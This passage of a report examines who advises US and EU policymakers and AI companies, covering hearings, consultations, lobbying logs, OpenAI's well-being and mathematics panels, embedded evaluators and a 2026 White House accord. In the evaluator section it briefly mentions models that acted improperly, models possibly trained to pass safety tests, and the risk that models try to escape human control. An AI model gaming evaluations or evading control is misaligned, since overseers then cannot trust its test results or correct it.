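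This explanation fits corporations less well, because they were not among the most analytical witnesses. They may come early because they know the facts about their own industry, or because they want to influence a policy before anyone drafts it. If the usual pattern holds for AI, companies and academics speak while the main choices are still open, and unions speak when a chair already has a text to defend.

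Party also affects who is invited to testify. When the president and the House majority belong to different parties, the share of federal officials among witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points, mostly at hearings on the president's own priorities. The share from universities and think tanks rises by two points, from an average of about nine percent. This supports the prediction that leaders prefer advisers whose aims are close to theirs, because committees call fewer officials even though officials often know most about how a policy would work in practice. The effect is modest, though, and academics also have relevant knowledge.

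But a committee can hear many researchers and still get only one side's evidence. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas, LaPira and Wang on the research that congressional committees and think tanks use. Of the papers cited by groups aligned with either party, only 5% were cited by both sides.

After Congress lost its in-house technology experts, it seems to have heard less from outside ones too. Until 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for Congress, and its staff helped committees sort through competing scientists. That year, a new Republican majority in the House eliminated its funding. Two House committees, the science committee and Energy and Commerce, had relied heavily on the office. Ban and colleagues found that the share of these committees' witnesses who came from universities and think tanks fell by about a quarter compared with other committees.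 The drop lasted, although the committees might have been expected to invite more scientists to fill the gap.

Two committees are a small sample, and the House cut staff on all its committees at the same time, which may have hurt the most technical committees more than others. Still, the result suggests that in-house experts and outside advisers are not simply substitutes for each other. A government that weakens a body like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may also lose the people who know which outsiders to call.

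### Six Senate hearings on AI

No count on that scale exists for AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She classified the 21 witnesses by affiliation, then searched 15 hours of testimony for recurring assumptions.

| Leach's label | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
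| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| Technology industry, formerly or alongside another label | 5 | Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Academia, no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell |
| Media companies and associations | 3 | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan (New Hampshire) |

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and at one point puts the number at ten of sixteen, which doesn't match her list. On that list, 38% of the witnesses are labeled only as industry, and 62% have some connection to the industry. The higher figure is a poor measure of adviser bias because it includes five people with mixed or former ties, some of whom are among the industry's best-known critics. Saunders, for example, had left OpenAI and testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives".

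The list has no federal officials and no union representatives. The lack of officials is more surprising. If each witness had the usual 25% chance of coming from a federal agency, the chance that none of the 21 did would be about 1 in 400. Unions supply so few witnesses to Congress that the chance of hearing none would be about 60%, even with no bias against them.

Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three assumptions: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead because they build American values into it. She argues that senators dropped the caveats that witnesses had included. For example, Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but current systems could not. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

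It is less clear that senators got these ideas from the companies. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally, that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The most extravagant claim about benefits, a value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Senators and executives may just have shared beliefs that were already common in Washington. Separating these explanations would require comparing these hearings with others that had few industry witnesses.

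The fate of that letter shows that testifying at a hearing does not guarantee influence. Bengio had signed it too, and both men testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal noted there that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been predicting the outcome rather than rejecting the idea, but the two most prominent scientists in the room had not persuaded him that a pause was realistic.

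Leach's six hearings are also a small part of the total. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 AI hearings in 2023 alone, but it analyses what the lawmakers said, not who testified. *C-QUERI* (2025), a public dataset of 16,130 hearings, lists 69,149 witnesses with their affiliations, but its transcripts stop in April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

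Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power with AI executives, academics and people who put AI to use at large companies, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is much the same mix as in 2023, but one roundtable is not enough to establish a trend.

### What people write to regulators

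Written consultations are open to people who would not be invited onto a committee. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares who answered government consultations on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24% and non-profits 14%. The mix varied significantly between countries. The paper attributes this to local concerns about AI and to how each government publicised and designed its consultation, so a ministry can change who answers by changing the publicity or design, without excluding anyone.

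Tran and colleagues examined who sent comments to US agencies about AI and what evidence the comments contained. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and kept 40 AI consultations, run by ten agencies, that had led to an official response such as a report or guidance. These consultations had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, then appendices, unreadable files and near-identical letters from organised campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

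The length filter changes which group appears largest. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments, or 61% of all comments the agencies received. Companies wrote 27% of the remaining comments, more than any other group. Excluding short comments makes sense in a study of evidence, because few of them contain any, but an official who wanted to know how many people shared a concern would need them.

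Tran and colleagues used a language model to pull out each sentence that cited a source, together with its link, footnote or reference. They tested the model on 101 comments that they had marked by hand. It found 90% of the citing sentences, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules for the obvious cases and a second model with web access for some of the rest. They checked 623 of the second model's confident answers, and 620 were right. The researchers themselves coded the cases where it was unsure.

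Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared commenters at the same comment length. The middle column below combines their estimate for companies with their ratios for the other groups.

| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Companies | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times (may be chance) |
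| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | about 8 times |

Companies mostly cited websites. Universities' lead came mainly from research articles, while civil society groups cited every kind of source more often than companies did. Tran and colleagues take this breadth as a sign that civil society groups act as honest brokers, who widen a regulator's options. That seems generous, because a campaign group can cite nine different sources that all support its position, and the researchers acknowledge they did not examine what each citation was for.

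#### Why this counts against capture, and how far

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments on AI alone. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described a danger called information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator by submitting large amounts of technical material. But companies cite less technical evidence than other commenters, whereas information capture would lead them to cite more. They are also not unusually likely to cite their own work. The 38 organisations that account for 55% of all self-citations include 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities. Tran and colleagues add that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

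Their method may miss some of what Wagner had in mind. She was concerned with sheer volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes differences in volume. A company can also describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and it has the most power over a regulator when it alone has the information. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cite legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. A company could leave the legal argument to its association and send a short letter of its own.

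The attached reports and articles that Tran and colleagues excluded might matter too. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found organised interests submitting massive comments, apparently to "pack the record" for later lawsuits. Much of that material would be in attachments. However, only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so including the attachments would probably not reverse the result.

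When companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. The figure for universities was 39%, though they cited their own work much more often. Preprints are normal in AI research and many are good, but a regulator reading one from a company has only the company's word that the method is sound.

### Being cited and being followed

These counts don't show what agencies do with the comments. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of federal rules on all subjects, Love found that about two thirds of citations to comments came with no change in a rule's binding text. Love tracked those changes separately because an agency can cite a comment in a final rule's preamble, where it explains its reasoning and discusses the comments, without conceding anything to the commenter.

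Agencies were especially likely to cite well-resourced groups whose comments they rejected, which fits Love's view that agencies are preparing for court. US agencies are legally required to respond to comments, an obligation that *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* traces through decades of court decisions. The groups with the most money are the most likely to sue, so an agency that discusses a company's comment at length may be worried about a lawsuit rather than persuaded by the company's experts.

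A count of citations can be a misleading measure of influence. Suppose an agency cites 90 comments from companies and 10 from universities, and changes its rule in response to 27 of the company comments and five of the university ones. About a third of the citations lead to a change, as in Love's data. Companies get nine times as many citations as universities and more than five times as many changes, but half of the cited university comments lead to a change, compared with 30% of the company ones. Whether companies have more influence in this example depends on whether influence means total effect or the persuasiveness of a single comment.

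*When Will They Listen?* examines rules with large economic effects and reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. This figure is not directly comparable with Love's because it counts issues instead of citations. Agencies changed something more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy. They gave their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy in response, which fits Love's account.

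Other researchers disagree about who benefits. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence on rules, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that it did. Tran and colleagues also report that recent computer analyses of large numbers of comments found weak links at best between what commenters wanted and what the rules contained. Nobody can yet settle the question for AI, because many AI consultations have not led to a binding rule.

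### Meetings

Private meetings far outnumber public appearances. In the summer of 2023, Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* reported that almost 50 people had spoken at congressional hearings and briefings on AI since May. Hundreds of private meetings took place over the same period. Later that year, Senate leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "insight forums" on AI with more than 150 guests. The guest lists were published, but a count of witnesses would leave these guests out because the forums were not hearings.

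Private contact, which witness counts leave out, can also affect how a public hearing goes. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thought senators treated Altman so warmly at his first hearing partly because he had already dined privately with lawmakers. AI Now Institute's *Congress Is Racing to Regulate AI* contrasts his reception with the clashes that the heads of Facebook and Google had faced.

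Lobbying registers record some of this activity. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Companies and business-aligned trade groups had hired about 85% of them. American lobbyists have to disclose their clients and subjects but not each meeting, so the register doesn't show which officials they met.

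#### European and British logs

The European Union's logs are a more direct record of meetings. Commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, and the Commission extended the rule to other managers in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used these logs to count senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Of the 97 meetings, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with an academic or research institute.

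The group has an interest in finding that companies get too much access, but it worked from public entries that anyone can check. The count of one academic meeting probably understates how much research reached the Commission. Officials also read papers, order studies and consult expert groups, one of which, with 52 members, had already advised on the policy that led to the AI Act.

British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings every three months, giving the organisation and a brief purpose. The entries are often too vague to be useful, as when readers can't tell from "to discuss technology policy" whether AI came up. Special advisers, who may see a minister every day, have long had to list little more than their contacts with senior media figures.

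Each meeting in a log also counts the same, whoever attended. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. A researcher might count that as one meeting or three, and might also count a junior minister's courtesy call on a start-up as one meeting. Anyone comparing Britain with the EU would first need rules for such cases and for which officials to include.

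### Access and influence

Companies' share varies widely between channels, even allowing for differences in what counts as a company. The hearing figures include trade associations and businesses of all kinds, while the written consultation figures include only individual companies.

| Channel | Business share | Who decides who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearings on all subjects, 1960–2018 | 17% | Mostly committee chairs |
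| Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–2024 | 52% | Mostly committee chairs |
| Australia's AI consultation | 24% | Anyone who writes |
| US AI consultations, longer comments only | 27% | Anyone who writes |
| Senior European Commission officials' AI meetings, 2023 | 87% | Officials, often choosing among those who ask |

Business is best represented in meetings where officials choose whom to see, and least represented, at least among the AI channels, where anyone can write in. Favouritism is one possible explanation, but companies can also afford staff in Brussels to request meetings, which a professor usually can't. Officials also have good reasons to accept, because anyone drafting rules for frontier models has to find out how developers test them, and only a few companies know.

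Access is therefore a weak and sometimes misleading sign of influence. A company may ask for ten meetings because it expects to lose, and still lose, but it has no need to ask for any if the minister already agrees with it. If extra advisers with a shared interest add little, as in Krishna and Morgan's model, the 84 business meetings might have influenced the Commission much less than one would expect from their number. The shortage of other visitors would then matter more, because an official who meets one academic a year has few chances to hear a company's claims challenged.

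Researchers can get closer to measuring influence by looking for changes that follow advice, as Love did with the text of rules. They can also study what happens when a source of advice disappears, as Ban and colleagues did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Meeting logs do not yet allow Love's method because they omit what visitors asked for. If the Commission published the papers that lobbyists bring to meetings, researchers could compare each request with the next draft of the law.

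## What AI companies did with their outside advisers

Unlike senior European officials, AI companies do not have to log their meetings with experts, and they rarely publish the advice they get. Outsiders know about company panels mainly from the companies' own announcements, leaks to journalists, and advisers who write about their work. These sources are more likely to cover dramatic cases. The public may never hear of a council that quietly persuades a company to fix a product before launch, or of one that the company ignores if no member complains.

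### Councils from 2019 to 2024

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. They included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Few technology panels have covered such a range of political views. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her statements on transgender people and immigration, and Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it. Google lost the support of many employees by choosing members with different views, which matters because it depends on engineers, who are scarce.

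Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, consulted its standing ethics board. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones to protect schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The public resignations and the criticism around them probably stopped Smith, since the board's private vote had not. But those members could not resign again, and Axon had few advisers left to consult about its next product.

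OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after several people left its safety teams. Fortune (2024) named five of them, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and a researcher whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. The committee consisted mostly of insiders, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*. Its members included chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors and the executives who ran the safety work it was supposed to assess. OpenAI also promised to involve outside specialists, but at first named only two.

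That September OpenAI turned the group into a board committee without Altman, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it the power to delay a launch. Advisory councils rarely have such power. But Kolter is also a director of OpenAI, so he is less of an outsider than an ordinary adviser.

Meta also set up an openly commercial advisory group in 2024 to give it occasional advice on "strategic opportunities" in its technology and products. The four members were Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tobi Lütke of the online-shop company Shopify, and the investors Nat Friedman and Charlie Songhurst. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Responsible AI Institute objected, in comments carried by Nordot, that all four were white men from technology companies and that nobody represented civil society. Her description is accurate, but Meta had not presented the group as a safety panel.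 Four technology entrepreneurs may give good advice on products, but they are likely to overlook the same things.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' job as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for all ages. The company had already consulted many of them informally that year. EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West* suggests that the council was more likely a response to scrutiny from regulators and parents, and points to a wrongful-death lawsuit. Both explanations could be right, because a company facing lawsuits over its product's effects on mental health needs people who understand those effects.

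The eight members of OpenAI's expert council were David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. Most of them study how technology affects mental health or child development. But the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. This was a serious gap because critics were blaming OpenAI's chatbot for a death.

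The members did not seem hostile to the product, which made any warning from them more credible, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Dennis-Tiwary had co-founded Arcade Therapeutics and creates digital games for mental health. De Choudhury said that a bond with a machine can be better than nothing for people without human connection.

#### The warning about adult mode

Altman announced a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT hours after OpenAI had introduced the council, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He had not told his employees in advance. He argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world". He also suggested the feature would increase growth and revenue.

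| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council, and Altman announces the plan |
| December 2025 | First planned launch date; OpenAI moves it to early 2026 |
| January 2026 | The council warns against the feature |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI delays the launch again |
| Later in March 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports the warning |
| 25 March 2026 | The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI has shelved the feature with no new date |

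Council members had expressed strong reservations about the plan before January. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which carries the *Journal*'s report, says OpenAI then told them it was going ahead. At the January meeting they were unanimous and furious, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the X-rated chats. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". This account comes from unnamed people, and the council has not published its advice.

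In response, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the feature would produce text but no erotic images, voice or video. She said OpenAI trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and had a plan to monitor long-term effects. These measures partly address the council's concerns, but they deal with how to launch the feature safely, and the council had objected to launching it at all.

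#### Why OpenAI dropped it

Errors in the age checks explain why OpenAI delayed erotic chats better than they explain why it dropped them. OpenAI's system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would let 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week into erotic chats. In late March the error rate was still above 10%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). But OpenAI considered this normal for the industry and was still trying to lower the rate, which would be a reason to postpone the feature rather than abandon it.

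The engineers had also struggled to build the feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that models OpenAI had taught to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain, and that training data including such content led the models to produce illegal scenarios too. OpenAI's official reason for the March delay, however, was that it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

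Investors probably had more influence on the final decision. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* interprets the *Financial Times* report to mean that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. Investors had a recent example of the risk in Grok, the model from OpenAI's rival xAI, which had generated fake nude images of real people, including children. OpenAI also shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week and said it was dropping "side quests", so it might have cut the adult mode then even if no adviser had objected.

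The council's contribution is harder to judge. The first delay came before the January meeting, and OpenAI had told the members that it would go ahead despite their concerns. But the company later said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and attachment was one of the council's main worries. Either the advice eventually persuaded OpenAI, or the company used it to justify a decision it had made for other reasons.

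The advice may have mattered more once it was public. OpenAI only delayed its plan while the warning was private, but shelved it within weeks of the *Journal*'s report. The report may have alarmed investors and staff. A unanimous warning from OpenAI's own experts would also have helped any family that later sued, and the company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. A council can therefore make a decision riskier for a company without changing its leader's mind.

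OpenAI credits its advisers with some smaller changes. It says that individual members helped it choose which parental controls to build first, and that their comments shaped the tone of its messages to families about teenagers in distress. Its account is plausible, and the changes did not threaten an important product. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed only six members, and Johansen and Przybylski were not among them. OpenAI gives no reason there, and their absence may have nothing to do with the adult mode.

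### The mathematicians' independent group

OpenAI's next panel arose from a dispute with mathematicians. On 8 September 2026 the company published an unreleased model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies were using unsolved problems to test models and might close off lines of research without adding to human understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

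On 21 September OpenAI reported that the same model had solved over 100 other open problems, but did not say which ones. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and led them to discuss how best to inform the field.

#### From company board to independent group

OpenAI approached some of the future members of AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, about an external advisory board, but they agreed with the company to create an independent group instead and invited the other members themselves, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some press reports had credited OpenAI with forming the group. The nine members are unpaid, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. The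 Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and member of AGMAI, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that nobody else takes part in the nine members' conversations. He says that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they ask for advice. These requirements suggest that members may see unpublished material, but neither Hairer nor the group describes what OpenAI has shown them.

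The group may offer unsolicited advice and comment publicly on OpenAI's effect on mathematics, but it will not advise the company on how fast to advance its internal mathematical research, according to *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026). The pace of research matters a great deal to OpenAI's competitive position. With both panels, the company was more willing to accept advice on how to carry out its plans than on whether to pursue them.

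#### Doubts about who was chosen

Hairer concedes that the nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians. All of them work at well-known institutions in the United States or western Europe, and the field did not elect them. OpenAI chose the first few people to approach, so it had some indirect influence on who joined later. Still, it did not end up with a group of supporters. Hairer had signed, and may have helped to write, the open letter against the companies' approach.

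He expected the companies to use the group's statements for publicity, and he knew they could ignore its advice. He joined partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as hostile to technology. Jerome Buzzi was unconvinced, and commented under Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

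The group tried to make up for its narrow membership by asking other mathematicians for their views, and it received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, eight days after announcing itself. This was much faster than the UN's panel, but the group's question was narrower and its members already knew the field's standards. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations, though a plurality may be less than a majority.

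#### What OpenAI did with the advice

The members immediately used their freedom to go well beyond the question of how to release results. They first asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models, then set out what a company should do if it tested them anyway. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, and said it had drawn on the group's advice.

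| The group's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | It announced three more results on 26 October |
| Publish significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after the announcement of 100 solved problems |
| Name the model and publish prompts, a summary of its reasoning, time and cost | Estimates of computing power and ten summaries of reasoning, but no prompts or model name |
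| Put proofs into a form that a computer can check, as far as possible | Done for 127 of the 372 problems |
| Explain how the company chose problems and how many similar ones its models failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems tried, without data on which were too hard |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it explores alternatives run by mathematicians |
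| Pay for work to help people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops and conferences |

OpenAI might have done some of this without the group. It had already published a computer-checkable proof of its Navier–Stokes result before the group existed, so the 127 proofs are weak evidence of influence. The total number of problems tried is a better candidate, because the September announcement contained little detail and companies have a motive to report only their successes. Still, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the total does not show how often the model fails.

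OpenAI also published its results in a way that limited how much mathematicians could learn from them. The ten summaries of reasoning cover less than 3% of the 372 families. OpenAI admitted that unchecked proofs might contain errors and promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The group had wanted companies to do as much of that work as their models could before publishing, so that mathematicians would not have to.

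The group said that its participation did not validate OpenAI's results and that publication was only a first step towards understanding them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI, arguing that the company had displayed power rather than scholarship by releasing over 700 files at once. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao shared the association's statement.

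OpenAI became more secretive later in October, when it claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound, but withheld the 1,147-page proof. A "shepherding committee" of five physicists would decide what to do with it and first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. There are good reasons to check before publishing. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues had found that the computer-checked proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thought the result was probably right. But until other mathematicians can read the Yang–Mills proof, they have only the committee's judgement to go on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that many of those who met in London on 29 October did not think AI companies were keeping their promises of transparency.

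Despite its limits, the mathematicians' group is much easier to assess than the well-being council. Anyone can compare the group's published advice with what OpenAI released, whereas the public learned of the council's January warning only through a leak. But the council had the harder task, because it asked OpenAI to give up a product, while most of the mathematicians' requests would have required only some work and a little less secrecy.

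### Evaluators inside the companies

Both panels depended on OpenAI for most of their facts about its models. Embedded evaluators could avoid part of this problem by examining the systems and records themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, after incidents that summer in which their models had acted improperly. Leaders of several other companies also spoke in favour of the idea.

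More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations quickly set out what they thought the promise should mean. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, they asked for five things:

1. Evaluators must be independent of the company, control what they write, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
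3. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
4. Companies must not retaliate over unflattering results, for example by suing or cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators need the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The second condition is unusual because it requires diverse expertise and provides a way to make disagreement public. The signatories also disagree among themselves. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the more sceptical Arvind Narayanan. Some have a conflict of interest, since they run or work for evaluation organisations that could win this work. This does not make the conditions wrong, but companies may reasonably want a say in the details.

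It is too early for much evidence of what the companies have delivered. The signatories cite early uses of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, but one of their examples, a METR risk report from May 2026, predates the promises. A real test would be the publication of a report that a company wanted withheld, including a description of what the evaluators had been able to see.

Evaluators may get weak evidence even with full access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports that evaluators have less power than the companies and may have conflicts of interest. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make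 the results useful.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could check. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. If she is right, companies should first publish the evidence and reasoning behind their claims so that many outsiders can examine them. Embedded evaluators could still help by finding out what evidence exists.

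#### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia unveiled a voluntary agreement. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it.

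A board committee with real authority could act on an auditor's findings that managers would prefer to ignore. OpenAI's 2024 committee is a possible model. But the companies can choose their auditors, and no law requires them to keep the accord. NPR took the accord as a sign that the government would not regulate for now. Companies that want to avoid regulation therefore have a reason to sign, and some reason to keep their promises while lawmakers are watching. Laws that require audits do not depend on this incentive.

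### What pushes companies to ask, and to stop listening

Pressure from lawsuits and regulators is clearest in the case of the well-being council. In a March 2026 financial document for investors, OpenAI listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business. A company that plans to go public has a further reason to show it takes such risks seriously, since buyers of its shares will ask about them. But the fear of being sued can also encourage a company to deliberately avoid learning about harms its products may cause.

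Competition puts companies that delay at a disadvantage, which may explain why a company will discuss how to publish a proof but will not let advisers slow its research. Joint promises reduce this disadvantage, because a company loses less by accepting an auditor when its rivals accept one too. That may be partly why six companies signed the accord together. Their leaders still disagree about how much delay is worthwhile. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have called for slower development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes it.

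Employees can put pressure on a company faster than courts can. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He campaigns for more such pressure, so he has a reason to stress its success. Google's experience in 2019 supports his argument, and the departure of a senior OpenAI employee over the adult mode perhaps does too. But resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time. Two researchers who had worked at OpenAI publicly criticised how companies handle risk when they resigned in autumn 2026. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had by then moved to Anthropic.

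Public criticism can change a company's position without an expert panel. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have barred states from requiring independent evaluations of AI companies, even while it was promising to admit evaluators voluntarily. After heavy criticism online, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws and let states set standards for evaluators. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better and attributed the problem to communication, but Wiblin sees a real disagreement over who may stop a dangerous project. He accepts that Anthropic has reason to distrust a federal administration that has been hostile to it.

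#### The dispute over talking to outside reviewers

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Mediafax, OpenAI accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The three replied in a letter to the board that they had acted within their duties, and they called their dismissal terrible for those who remained. OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

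The researchers worried that humans may soon be unable to follow the reasoning that models write out before acting. An OpenAI research manager wrote in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations on this, so the open dispute is about their behavior, not their technical advice. Wiblin reports that the three say OpenAI gave them weak and differing reasons for their dismissal, in meetings held at the same hour. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust but would not say exactly what that was. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right.

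OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep secrets about unreleased models, but outside reviewers often need employees to tell them where to look. If staff believe an informal conversation could get them fired, reviewers may miss the most important problem even with full access to the company's computers. OpenAI could reduce this risk without giving up secrecy by stating in advance which reviewers employees may talk to and what they may discuss.

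### The cases compared

The dates in the table are when each company set up or announced its panel, except for Axon's, which is the date of the resignations.

| Panel | Who sat on it | Asked before the decision, with the facts? | Answered in public? | Did the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Eight outsiders with varied politics | No, Google dissolved it first | No advice to answer | No, though staff pressure ended the council |
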